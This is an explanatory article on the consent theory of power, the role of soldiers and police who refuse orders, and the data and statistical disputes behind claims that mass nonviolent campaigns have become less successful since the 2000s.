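# The falling success rate of mass nonviolent protest and the role of soldiers and police who refuse orders

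## Why governments depend on people who obey

Civil resistance, often called nonviolent resistance, is organised collective action by unarmed people to force political change. It usually takes the form of protests, strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate with the authorities. Much of it has limited aims, such as a wage rise or the repeal of a law. Political scientists use the term maximalist campaign for a sustained mass effort to remove a country's leadership, end a foreign occupation or win independence. Examples include the campaign that drove out Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and the street protests that ended Abdelaziz Bouteflika's presidency in Algeria in 2019.

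A government facing mass protest can make concessions, wait for the crowds to tire, or send in its security forces (the army, police, paramilitary units and intelligence services). An order to use force passes from the president through a minister, a general or police chief, and officers to thousands of people who have to walk towards the crowd with batons or rifles and use them. If enough of them refuse, no repression takes place, whoever holds the formal right to command. The people who carry out orders therefore have a veto, though no law grants it and they can lose their careers or their lives for using it.

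Scholars have long written about people's power to block a government's actions by refusing to carry them out, and many conclude that mass campaigns tend to win when soldiers or police stop obeying. More recently, researchers who count campaigns across the world have found that nonviolent ones have succeeded less often since the 2000s than before. Both findings bear on how far citizens can change what a government does by acting or threatening to act.

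### Rule by consent

The French judge Étienne de La Boétie gave an early version of this idea in *Servitude volontaire*, an essay on tyranny written around 1550. He asked why a million people put up with one man who has two eyes and two hands like everyone else. He concluded that the tyrant depends on his subjects to spy and beat people for him, and that they could refuse. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he told them, and argued that they could bring the tyrant down without attacking him if they stopped supporting him.

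But a nation rarely decides anything all at once, and La Boétie went on to explain why people keep obeying. Five or six people have the ruler's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, six thousand hold posts under the six hundred, and below them a great many more gain something, large or small, from the tyranny. He thought this chain mattered far more than the ruler's guards, who in Rome had killed more emperors than they saved. If he was right, ending a tyranny requires many people to decide separately to stop obeying, including many who stand to lose by it.

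Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, stated the point as a general law: "Force is always on the side of the governed", because they far outnumber their rulers, who therefore have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs about whether the government benefits them and whether it has a right to rule. He also answered the objection that a ruler can simply frighten people. One man's bodily strength doesn't reach far, so his subjects fear him because they believe that others will obey him, and those others obey partly for the same reason. This kind of obedience depends on expectations, which can last for decades and then collapse within hours.

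Hume's argument contains a narrower one. He wrote that an emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts" against their wishes, but had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler may therefore be able to do without the population's consent as long as he has the consent of the people with weapons. The broad claim that governments need everyone's cooperation and the narrow claim that they need their enforcers' cooperation are often given the same name, but they have quite different implications for what a mass protest can achieve.

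Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist, rebuilt the argument around a distinction between power and violence. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) defined power as the human ability to act in concert, which belongs to a group and disappears when the group falls apart. Violence relies on implements, and a few people with good ones can do a great deal of it. She thought governments had always had absolute superiority in a contest of violence against violence, but only while the army and police were "prepared to risk their lives and use their weapons", as she wrote in the essay version, *Reflections on Violence* (1969). Her example was Charles de Gaulle, who left Paris during the revolt of May 1968 to ask his generals in Germany for their support and made concessions to get it. She observed that he would not have needed to go if commands had been enough. She thought robot soldiers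 might overturn all this, because a ruler would no longer have to win over human helpers.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, made the idea usable for activists. He wrote in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that a ruler must direct other people's behaviour, draw on human and material resources, maintain a system of punishment and run a bureaucracy. In his account, all of this power comes from the cooperation of the general population, institutions and specialised personnel. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Social Power and Political Freedom* (2016), a selection from one of Sharp's books, includes his rough rule that rulers lose power in proportion to how much cooperation people withdraw, but only if people can keep withholding it despite punishment. Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, calls this the consent theory of power and lists habit,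 fear of sanctions, moral obligation and self-interest among the reasons Sharp gave for obedience. "Consent" here includes grudging obedience as well as approval.

Sharp's followers gave the theory its best-known image, the pillars of support, in which the ruler is a roof held up by the police, the army, the civil service, the courts, the media and business. Helvey used the image to teach trainee organisers in *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict*, where he contrasted a "monolithic" model of power, in which everything flows down from the top, with a "pluralistic" one. The Commons Library guide *Pillars of Support* lists things rulers cannot do by themselves, from collecting taxes and training the police to milking a cow. Organisers who use this model go through the pillars one at a time and ask which people in each might withdraw their support. Helvey also distinguished pulling a pillar, which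 means winning over the people in an institution, from pushing it, which means attacking them and may well unite them.

### The case that force is enough

Many serious thinkers have considered it naive to believe that governments depend on obedience. The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the rule of men over men by means of violence that is considered legitimate. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills called violence "the ultimate kind of power", and Mao Zedong said that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun. Franz Borkenau, writing in 1937 after the defeat of the Spanish revolution, emphasized technology. He expected every future revolution to face the most modern and ruthless machinery in existence, and he thought the age in which revolutions could run their own course was over.

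*Going, going, gone?* (Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, 2022) sets out the argument as it appears in present-day political science, then argues against it. In this argument, a ruler buys the loyalty of the people who matter most. He watches everyone else and represses early, so each potential protester has reason to fear standing alone. If a crowd gathers anyway, his military superiority leaves him well placed to win.

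Arendt replied to Borkenau that the gap between the weapons states have and those people can muster, "from beer bottles to Molotov cocktails and guns", had always been so wide that better weapons hardly changed it, yet revolutions had succeeded throughout the century. This refutes the claim that superior arms always decide the outcome, but it doesn't show how often they do. Sharp had a further reply, which he called political jiu-jitsu. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, explains that brutal attacks on peaceful protesters can outrage onlookers, bring more people into the movement and reduce support for the ruler.

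The consent theorists also acknowledged limits to their argument. La Boétie granted that people often have to obey force, as the Athenians did under the Thirty Tyrants after losing a war. Arendt thought Gandhi's strategy would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of England. In her view, Soviet tanks could also prevail over Czechoslovakia's almost entirely nonviolent population in 1968, though with difficulty. The soldiers in that invasion were foreign and had no obligations to the local people.

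People who think government rests on force and people who think it rests on consent can agree that a ruler needs enforcers, and that loyal enforcers may hold down a population that hates the government. They still disagree on the factual questions of how often that loyalty breaks and whether unarmed crowds can help to break it.

### How protest puts pressure on a government

Protest can hurt a government through economic disruption, through persuasion of elites and voters, or through refusal by the people who enforce its orders.

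Economic disruption includes strikes, boycotts and unpaid taxes. It relies on the broad version of the consent theory and can succeed even if every soldier obeys, because an army can clear a street more easily than it can run a port or a tax office. Gleditsch and colleagues stress that mass nonviolent campaigns usually gather in the cities that supply most of a state's revenue, whereas many armed rebellions persist in poor border regions that a government can neglect. Burma's ruler Ne Win held office for 19 years through numerous such rebellions, then resigned in 1988 when a largely nonviolent uprising broke out.

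Persuasion works on people who can change the government's course from inside or vote it out. Ministers and party bosses may decide that the leader has become a liability, and judges or election officials may start acting independently again. In Yugoslavia in 2000, the electoral committee revised its earlier ruling on the election while crowds were in the streets, and Slobodan Milošević conceded.

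Refusal by soldiers and police is an example of the narrow version. Writers on civil resistance give it so much attention because it removes the government's means of responding to the other two kinds of pressure. A general strike, for example, is harder for a government to withstand if the army is unwilling to break it.

In practice these pressures are hard to separate. After weeks of protest, Algeria's President Bouteflika withdrew his candidacy for a fifth term in March 2019, then promised to resign by the end of April. The protests continued, the army called for his removal on grounds of ill health, and he resigned the next day. One can credit his fall to the generals or to the protesters who pushed them to act. Gleditsch and colleagues compare this problem to doctors disagreeing about a patient's underlying cause of death.

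They avoided this problem by asking only whether leaders lost office. Using records of national leaders from 1945 to 2006, they compared years with a maximalist campaign to years without one. In their simplest estimates, a leader's risk of losing office was about 85 per cent higher during a nonviolent campaign and about 32 per cent higher during a violent one. The gap remained when they allowed for wealth, growth, regime type and other differences. Size explains part of it, as the median nonviolent campaign in their data had 100,000 participants, while the median armed conflict had 4,000 fighters. They do not attribute the gap to nonviolence itself, because movements that can fill a capital city tend to choose nonviolence, while those that cannot tend to take up arms.

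This is decent evidence against the belief that unarmed people pose no threat to an armed state. It is much weaker evidence for any particular mechanism because, as the paper acknowledges, its measure cannot separate the damage done by public non-compliance from the effect of defections within the elite. A leader's exit may also fall well short of what a campaign wanted. When Hosni Mubarak left office in Egypt in 2011, the generals took over.

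### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

The march in Leipzig, East Germany, on the evening of 9 October 1989 shows what refusal can look like. Marches there had grown out of Monday prayers for peace at the Nikolaikirche, a church in the city centre, and over the preceding days police had beaten demonstrators in Leipzig and other cities. Erich Honecker, the head of the ruling party, had told his regional officials to prevent any further disturbances. That afternoon some 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the party's factory militias took up positions, with orders to stop the march and disperse it. Three days earlier the local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Historians have found no written order to open fire, but many people in the city expected one, four months after Chinese troops had obeyed orders to fire on protesters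 in Beijing.

About 70,000 people came. Some militiamen had stayed away from duty. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other well-known citizens in an appeal for calm, broadcast over the city's loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, had to decide whether to enforce the order against a crowd of that size, and he telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, said he would call back. As the marchers approached, Krenz had still not called, so Hackenberg and the police command told their forces to pull back and act only in self-defence. Krenz called with his approval after the crowd had gone by.

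The following Monday, more than 100,000 people marched. On 17 October the Politburo voted Honecker out. According to Gleditsch and colleagues, its members had begun to plan his removal because his hard line against the protests worried them and was alienating the Soviet Union. Honecker voted for his own dismissal because the Politburo customarily voted unanimously. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

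The people who hesitated that night were mostly commanders. No unit mutinied, and nobody knows what the men in the side streets would have done if given a firm order. Persuasion also played a part, as the three party secretaries' signatures show, and so did Soviet policy. In a 1988 memo quoted in Waging Nonviolence (2019), Georgy Shakhnazarov, a close aide to Mikhail Gorbachev, ruled out military means for "extinguishing" crises in Eastern Europe. East German officials could no longer count on Soviet tanks, which had crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, and the lack of reinforcements would have given commanders another reason to wait for instructions.

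### Protest as a gauge of leverage

Citizens' leverage over their government is hard to observe because much of it comes from the government anticipating resistance. A government that expects its police to refuse to carry out a plan will drop it, leaving no order, protest or refusal on record. Mass campaigns are among the few occasions when this leverage is tested openly. Researchers can count how many campaigns reach their goals and how often security forces defect, which can mean anything from quiet inaction to joining the other side. They can use both figures as rough measures of this leverage.

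*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on artificial intelligence, argues that citizens influence governments explicitly, above all through elections, and implicitly, because states need people to pay taxes, do the work and staff the security forces. It notes that rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, have less reason to listen to citizens. The paper also describes two checks that come from the security forces. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits, its own forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individuals and whole organisations can also refuse particular orders. The threat of unrest adds further pressure. If machines took over people's work, the paper argues, each of these reasons to heed the public would weaken.

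Their case rests on history and political theory, and they do not test it on campaign data. Protest success and defection are appealing indicators of how much governments depend on their citizens because they can be counted each year, but they measure only part of that dependence. Taxes, labour and elections also give citizens leverage over government, and a country where those work well may rarely see a maximalist campaign. The success rate can also fall if new campaigns face tougher governments or are less well organised, even when soldiers are as willing as before to refuse orders.

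## What the datasets count as a campaign and as a success

The success rate of mass campaigns depends on what counts as a campaign and what counts as a success. Most of the definitions come from one project, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), which the American political scientist Erica Chenoweth runs with several colleagues. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) used an early version, a list of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, to argue that nonviolent resistance had been more than twice as effective as violent resistance, with success rates of 53 per cent and 26 per cent. Much of the evidence for a later decline comes from newer versions of the same list, so its definitions matter for both claims.

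### How a campaign gets onto the list

In NAVCO, a campaign is a series of connected mass actions with at least 1,000 participants and a political goal. A single march does not qualify, however large. Chenoweth told the Harvard podcast PolicyCast that the research deliberately covers more than protest because there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own.

The goal also has to be maximalist. In a 2008 article that preceded the book, Stephan and Chenoweth listed two recent successes, the campaigns to remove Milošević in Serbia in 2000 and to get Syrian troops out of Lebanon in 2005. The rule has a few exceptions, 11 by Dworschak's (2023) count in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, a re-examination of the book's statistics.

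Coders then give the campaign a single label. They call it nonviolent if it relied predominantly on nonviolent methods, and violent if it used force as an insurgency or a revolution does. Some stone-throwing does not change the label, and neither does a violent flank, a minority that uses violence alongside a mainly nonviolent campaign. This leaves a lot of room for judgement. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, discussed a critic's objections to the dataset, and Dworschak lists them among several scholars who find it hard to say what a campaign's main method was. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (2022), found that incidental violence by protesters is more common in recent nonviolent campaigns than in earlier ones. A typical "nonviolent" campaign of the 2010s may therefore have been more violent than one of the 1980s.

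NAVCO exists in several versions, which differ in the years they cover and in what one row of the table describes.

| Version | One row describes | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | a whole campaign | 1900–2006 |
| 1.2 | a whole campaign | 1945–2014 |
| 1.3 | a whole campaign | 1900–2019 |
| 1.4 (unreleased) | a whole campaign | 1900–2021 |
| 2.0 | one year of a campaign | 1946–2006 |
| 2.1 | one year of a campaign | 1945–2013 |

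Success rates usually come from the whole-campaign files, which give each campaign one final outcome. The yearly files are suited to studying changes during a campaign, such as whether repression makes it grow. A third series, NAVCO 3.0, records single events from news reports. Chenoweth's website gives no release date for version 1.4, so the newest public list of whole campaigns stops in 2019. It omits the uprising against Myanmar's 2021 coup and all later mass protests.

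A newer project covers a wider range of campaigns. Chenoweth and Kang (2026), in *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, set out to include every reported episode that lasted more than a week and involved at least 1,000 people. They record each episode's goal but do not require it to be maximalist. They also code its size, duration, outcome and how the government's side behaved, in categories comparable to NAVCO's, so researchers can compare a campaign to bring down a president with a campaign to stop a law. The project relies on English-language sources, so its coverage is probably thinnest in places that foreign reporters seldom visit.

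### What counts as success

In NAVCO, a campaign succeeds if it reaches its stated goal within a year of its peak and the outcome is a direct result of its actions. HotNews' *Studiu* (2019), a Romanian news summary of the research, notes that the second condition excludes regime changes that follow a foreign military intervention. Coders record a limited success when a campaign falls short of its goal but wins significant concessions, such as some autonomy for a region that wanted independence, and a failure in all other cases.

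Most analyses then reduce these three codes to two, success and everything else. A movement that forced its government to legalise opposition parties can therefore be counted with one that the army crushed in a week. This makes sense as a strict test of whether campaigns win, but it is less suitable for measuring leverage, because a government that makes large concessions to stay in office has plainly had to respond to its citizens.

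The one-year limit is meant to keep the causal claim plausible, since the more time passes, the more other causes could explain the outcome. But it makes the result depend on when the coder decides a campaign starts and stops. In Poland, the trade union Solidarity emerged in 1980, the government imposed martial law in December 1981, and Solidarity won partly free elections in June 1989. Solidarity counts as a failure if the coder ends the campaign in 1981, but as a success if the coder treats the whole decade as one campaign.

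Coders must also judge whether an outcome was a direct result of the campaign. In Algeria in 2019, the crowds and the generals both contributed to Bouteflika's departure, and no rule can settle how large the crowds' share has to be. Readers who can check the date of a president's resignation still have to trust the coder about its cause.

Researchers usually calculate success rates only from campaigns that have ended. Campaigns still under way when a dataset closes have no outcome yet, and counting them as failures would lower the rate for the latest years.

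### Egypt, Syria and the campaigns left out

Egypt is the best-known case in which the result under the coding rule differs from most people's sense of what happened. Mass protests began on 25 January 2011, and Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. If the campaign's goal was to remove him, it succeeded completely in 18 days. The armed forces then governed until Mohamed Morsi, a leader of the Muslim Brotherhood, was elected in June 2012. A year later, huge crowds demanded that Morsi leave office too. The army deposed him on 3 July 2013, and in August security forces killed hundreds of his supporters in a single day. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the coup, became president in 2014.

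None of this changes the code for 2011, because the one-year window had closed before Morsi took office. A coder who applied the rule mechanically might even record a second success in 2013, since the protesters wanted Morsi gone and he lost the presidency. Egypt would then have two successful civil resistance campaigns in two and a half years, although a former general ended up in power. If a coder took the goal of 2011 to be ending the army's hold on politics, the same events would count as a limited success at most. The campaign's start date is also open to argument, because the Kefaya movement had been organising protests against Mubarak since 2005.

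*Why Civil Resistance Works* treats a campaign's success separately from what happens afterward, and uses other measures to support its claim that successful nonviolent campaigns lead to more durable democracies. This separation is reasonable, but it means that a high success rate shows only that citizens could remove rulers, and they may have had little say over who came next. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026), in the Journal of Democracy, describes a general problem in which mass movements bring down dictators and then struggle to secure democracy.

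Syria's uprising is hard to label as either violent or nonviolent. Protests began in March 2011 and were largely peaceful for the first months, while the government shot at the crowds. Military deserters announced the formation of the Free Syrian Army that July, and by the middle of 2012 the country was in a civil war. A dataset with one row for each year can show the change from mainly nonviolent to mainly violent. If there is only one row for each campaign, the coder has to either enter a failed nonviolent campaign and a separate armed one that followed it, or enter a single violent campaign, which would not record the nonviolent failure.

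Peaceful movements are more likely to take up arms when they are being shot at than when they are winning. If coders classify the ones that do as armed conflicts, the nonviolent category loses some of its failures and its success rate rises. Syria's Bashar al-Assad fell to an armed offensive in December 2024. No version of NAVCO covers 2024, and under the one-year rule his fall could not count as a success for the protesters of 2011.

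NAVCO excludes campaigns that seek only a change of policy, which is why the American civil rights movement is absent. In principle, it would also exclude a movement like the one in Kenya in June 2024, which achieved its original goal within days when President William Ruto withdrew a tax bill the day after protesters broke into parliament. Some of the protesters went on to make the maximalist demand that Ruto resign, which he did not do. A dataset limited to maximalist aims could record only the failure to remove him, not the withdrawal of the bill.

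This exclusion makes NAVCO's cases easier to compare, because removing a president is a similar task in most countries. It also means that the success rate covers only attempts to end a government. Citizens' power to influence taxes, wages or police conduct could rise or fall without affecting that rate, which is the main reason the wider entry rules of the Major Episodes of Contention data are useful.

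### Failures that nobody recorded

Historians record a campaign that topples a government whether or not it used violence. They often record a failed armed rebellion too, because people count the dead. But a few thousand people who march for some weeks, fill the jails and go home may leave almost no record for a researcher to find decades later. Dworschak compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. If nonviolent failures are missing from a dataset more often than other kinds of campaign, its nonviolent success rate is too high.

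The way Chenoweth and Stephan compiled the first list gives grounds for this worry. They took their nonviolent cases mainly from three works, then checked them against encyclopedias, case studies and the advice of about a dozen experts. According to Dworschak, one of the three works was about transitions from autocracy to democracy, so it leaned towards campaigns that had won. Another discussed a handful of selected cases. The third was a guide to "major examples" of civil resistance that emphasized Britain and used only English-language material held in British libraries. None of the three aimed to be complete, whereas the violent cases came largely from systematic lists of wars and insurgencies.

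The lists of violent campaigns also leave out some failures, a point often missing from the argument about missing cases. The Correlates of War project, one of the sources, sets a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes an armed group that the police wipe out in its first month. Dworschak argues that nonviolent failures go missing more often, which is plausible, but nobody has a complete list of either kind of failure to check this against.

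The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq did a partial check of NAVCO's coverage of South America. According to Dworschak, Lehoucq found 13 missing campaigns that he thought met NAVCO's criteria. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have applied different criteria. Alexei Anisin has argued that NAVCO omits many successful violent revolutions as well as failed nonviolent ones. Both omissions would make nonviolence look more successful compared with violence.

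Chenoweth and Stephan had anticipated the objection. They tested it by counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, to stand in for the many nonviolent failures that might have gone unrecorded. Violent campaigns still did not have the higher success rate. This is fairly strong evidence that missing cases cannot reverse the simple comparison of success rates. It does not show whether nonviolence itself explains the gap, because nonviolent campaigns differ from violent ones in other ways, such as their size and the governments they face.

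### Dworschak's replication

The book uses eight regressions, a type of statistical model, to estimate how much nonviolence adds to a campaign's chance of success after allowing for other differences. Dworschak reran all eight with the original data and code. His estimates matched those in the book, but the markings for statistical significance differed.

In three of the eight models, Chenoweth and Stephan print three stars next to an estimate for nonviolence that would not qualify for any stars on its own. Three stars normally mean that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in a hundred times. In the fullest model, the estimate is 0.43 and its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 0.68. According to a footnote, the stars refer to a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. In two other models, however, the stars refer to nonviolence alone.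 A reader who missed the footnote would think the result was much more consistent across the models than it was.

Two of the models adjust for the largest set of differences. One shows an advantage for nonviolence, but only at the lenient 10 per cent significance level. The other, which also adjusts for continent and decade, shows no clear advantage. Dworschak re-estimated both in a simpler form that gives results in percentage points. The advantage was about 20 points in the first model and about 12 in the second, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

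These two models use only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because the others lack data on at least one variable. The excluded campaigns include 28 failed nonviolent ones, which leaves only 21 such failures in the analysis. Dworschak used the 28 to simulate missing cases. He filled the gaps in their data with 50 sets of plausible values. He then added between one and five of these failures to the sample at random and reran the first model, repeating this 10,000 times for each number added. In most runs, adding a single failure pushed the result past the 10 per cent threshold.

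That finding is less damaging than it sounds, because the estimate was already close to the significance threshold and became only a little less certain when it crossed it. Dworschak's other test is more informative. He drew 10,000 new samples at random from the same 134 campaigns, a standard way to see how far a result depends on particular cases. Nonviolence had a positive effect in 93 per cent of the samples, but a statistically significant one (at the usual 5 per cent level) in only 16 per cent. When he made nonviolent failures twice as likely to enter a sample, to imitate a severe undercount, positive and negative effects came up about equally often.

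Even in that last scenario, the typical sample had 25 successes among 61 nonviolent campaigns, or 41 per cent, and 20 among 73 violent ones, or 27 per cent. The raw gap in success rates was smaller but still there. Nonviolent campaigns no longer had an advantage once the model allowed for the number of participants and the other differences.

Whether a model should control for the number of participants is probably the hardest question in this argument. Chenoweth and Stephan's theory is that nonviolence works largely because it draws bigger and more varied crowds. If so, comparing campaigns of equal size hides much of the effect they want to measure. Dworschak accepts this, and when he removed size from his two models, the advantage of nonviolence grew to about 34 and 26 percentage points. Most simulations then lost significance only after roughly 18 missing failures were added in one model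 and eight in the other. But size may also come before the choice of nonviolence. Gleditsch and colleagues argue that movements that can already fill a capital city tend to choose nonviolence, in which case leaving size out attributes some of its effect to nonviolence. Size is probably both a cause and a result of the choice, and no adjustment to these data can separate the two cleanly.

Dworschak concluded that the book does not provide robust statistical evidence that nonviolent campaigns were more effective than violent ones. He added that this is no reason to think that civil resistance fails or that violence works better. He thought the results suggest, at most, no difference between the two kinds of campaign.

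### The dispute of 2026

Crabtree and Holbein renewed the argument in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, a paper dated 27 April 2026, and answered the title's question with "Not Very". They wrote that the book had misreported some results in ways that made the data appear to support civil resistance when they did not. They also found that modest, reasonable changes to the models undid the results, and that factors missing from the models could explain them.

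Their remaining objection is to the book's use of instrumental variables. This technique isolates the effect of nonviolence by using something that pushes movements towards nonviolence but has no other influence on whether they win. Crabtree and Holbein consider the book's assumptions here implausible and its estimates unstable. Dworschak had raised a similar doubt. The instruments include scores for how democratic a country is and how much military and industrial power it has, and it is hard to believe that these affect a campaign's outcome only through the choice of tactics.

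At about the same time, Chenoweth and Stephan posted a two-page erratum to their book and 13 pages of corrected tables, both dated April 2026, along with an updated web appendix and an additional file of analysis code. The erratum replaces a 2019 list of corrections. The critique became public slightly later, on 5 May, when Holbein and Crabtree (2026) posted a version of it under a different title, *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* These dates do not show whether the critics' work prompted the corrections. Chenoweth and Stephan did not withdraw their main claim. The book's web page, which carries the erratum, still describes nonviolent campaigns as more than twice as effective as violent ones between 1900 and 2006.

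On 26 August 2026 Chenoweth and Stephan replied with a working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. Crabtree and Holbein maintain that comparisons across countries give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective, but they say explicitly that their results are not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Among the campaigns on the list, nonviolent ones won about twice as often, and no reanalysis has overturned that description. The critics have shown that inferring a causal advantage from it depends on contestable choices about which cases and variables to include. They have the stronger argument on causation so far, at least for the original 323 campaigns. Other researchers are studying the question with new data. Bivens and Thurber (2026), in *Resistance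 is Not Futile*, compiled data on the ethnic make-up of campaigns and found that those made up entirely of excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than those of privileged groups, but that minorities have still done better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones.

This debate compares nonviolent campaigns with violent ones, and it doesn't settle whether nonviolent campaigns succeed less often than they used to. If researchers overlooked the same share of failures in every decade, the recorded success rate would be too high throughout, but a fall in it would still reflect a real change. If they have become better at finding failures, the recorded rate would fall even if campaigns were succeeding as often as before. Dworschak thinks failures were easiest to miss before social media, and he notes that version 1.3 was the first in its series whose documentation mentions news articles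 as a source of candidate cases.

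## How far the success rate has fallen

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns rose for much of the late twentieth century, peaked in the 1990s and then fell. The most quoted figures come from *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020), which combined NAVCO 1.3 with the Major Episodes of Contention data. The success rate was above 40 per cent from the 1960s until about 2010, reaching 65 per cent in the 1990s, and was below 34 per cent in the 2010s.

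*The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023), citing Chenoweth's article, gives a success rate of only 21 per cent for the years just after 1945, when the series begins. The fall since the 1990s has undone much of the half-century rise that followed, but in 2019 the rate was still above 21 per cent.

Armed campaigns did worse. Their success rate had been falling since the 1970s, and only 8 per cent succeeded in the 2010s, so whatever made governments harder to overthrow in that decade affected armed campaigns too. Nonviolent campaigns have won about twice as often as armed ones since 1900, and they won about four times as often in the 2010s.

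Other published figures also show a decline, but differ slightly in the detail. Chenoweth and Shay, using NAVCO 2.1, date the decline from 2001, which fits a success rate that fell in the 2000s from its earlier peak but stayed above 40 per cent. *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*, an article in the American Christian magazine Sojourners, attributes to Chenoweth rates of around 70 per cent for the 1990s and around 30 per cent for 2010 to 2017. All these figures come from the same group of researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

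### More campaigns and more failures

The success rate can fall without the number of victories falling, if more campaigns begin. Chenoweth counted 60 nonviolent campaigns that began between 2000 and 2009, and 96 that began between 2010 and 2019, the most in any decade since 1900. If 45 per cent of the campaigns from the 2000s and 33 per cent of those from the 2010s eventually succeeded, victories would rise from 27 to 32, while failures would almost double, from 33 to 64.

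This sum overstates the number of victories in the 2010s, because many of those campaigns had not finished when the count closed. Fifteen nonviolent campaigns began in 2019, and another 24 were still going at the end of that year. Depending on how many of the 15 were over by then, between 57 and 72 of the decade's 96 campaigns had ended. A third of those is 19 to 24 victories. On these assumptions, the number of victories per year was about the same in the 2010s as in the 2000s, or slightly lower, and most of the drop in the success rate comes from additional failures.

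Some of the additional failures may be campaigns that earlier researchers would have missed. Chenoweth lists better access to news as one possible reason for the growth in nonviolent campaigns.

Citizens' leverage over a ruler depends on how often protest campaigns arise as well as how often they succeed. If twice as many campaigns each have half the chance of success, the ruler is in as much danger as before.

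The choice of unit can change whether the success rate appears to have fallen. Holmberg used NAVCO 2.1, the yearly version of the data, to calculate the share of campaign-years that ended in success. That share rose slightly, from 19.5 per cent of 256 campaign-years in 1945–99 to 21.6 per cent of 171 in 2000–13. Holmberg's explanation is that recent campaigns tend to be shorter. A campaign that fails after five years adds five unsuccessful rows to the data, while one that fails within weeks adds only one.

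His percentages also imply that unarmed campaigns succeeded about 50 times in the 55 years to 1999 and 37 times in the next 14 years, an increase from 0.9 a year to 2.6. The earlier average is a poor guide to the 1990s, because it combines that busy decade with several quiet ones.

### How much could be chance

Each decade's success rate is based on a few dozen campaigns, so chance could shift it considerably. Chenoweth's article gives the percentages but not the number of successes, so the calculation below uses illustrative counts. The data are available from Chenoweth on request.

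*Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) cites a study of 209 nonviolent maximalist campaigns between 1990 and 2020. Subtracting the 60 from the 2000s and the 96 from the 2010s leaves 53 for the 1990s and 2020 together, if the two counts are comparable. Forty is a cautious guess for the 1990s, and 60 is a reasonable one for campaigns that both began and ended in the 2010s. On those totals, 26 successes in the 1990s and 20 in the 2010s would give success rates of 65 and 33 per cent, close to the published ones.

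The standard 95 per cent interval for a success rate $p$ among $n$ campaigns is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for the 1990s is 0.075, which gives an interval of 50 to 80 per cent for the success rate. The interval for the 2010s is 21 to 45 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the size of the fall is uncertain, because the interval for the difference between the decades runs from about 13 to 51 percentage points.

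The evidence for a further fall after 2010 is much weaker. If 26 of the 60 campaigns of the 2000s succeeded (43 per cent), the success rate fell by 10 percentage points between the 2000s and the 2010s, with an interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 7.

The formula treats campaigns as independent, but the Arab uprisings of 2011 inspired one another, and so did the East European ones of 1989. When outcomes cluster like this, the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. The 1990s are also the best decade on record, so any comparison with them will show a decline. Measured against the decades before 1990, when the rate was somewhere above 40 per cent, the fall might be less than 10 points.

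The result also depends on how partial victories and unfinished campaigns are counted. Chenoweth reports that, of the nonviolent campaigns since 1900 that had ended by 2019, 51 per cent succeeded, 16 per cent had limited success and 33 per cent failed. The table applies that 16 per cent to both decades. It also shows the result if the other 36 campaigns that began in the 2010s had all failed or all succeeded.

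| Illustrative count | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Finished campaigns, full success only | 26 of 40 (65%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Finished campaigns, limited success included | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Unfinished campaigns all fail | no change | 20 of 96 (21%) |
| Unfinished campaigns all succeed | no change | 56 of 96 (58%) |

Counting limited successes raises both rates and leaves a gap of 30 points between them. The gap would narrow only if limited successes had become much more common. That is possible, because governments that have learned to survive protests may do so by making concessions.

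Unfinished campaigns affect the success rate more, but even if all of them had won, the rate for the 2010s would still be lower than for the 1990s. More than half would have to win to bring the decade's rate back above 40 per cent. One of the largest, in Hong Kong, has since lost. Its supporters won local elections in November 2019, but the following summer Beijing imposed a national security law that ended the protests.

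### The claim that nine in ten movements lose

The Nonviolent Action Lab, the research group that Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, says on its web page that opponents have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. About 10 per cent therefore avoided defeat, which is less than a third of the success rate in Chenoweth's 2020 article. The Lab does not list the movements on the page, give their number or define defeat, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figure.

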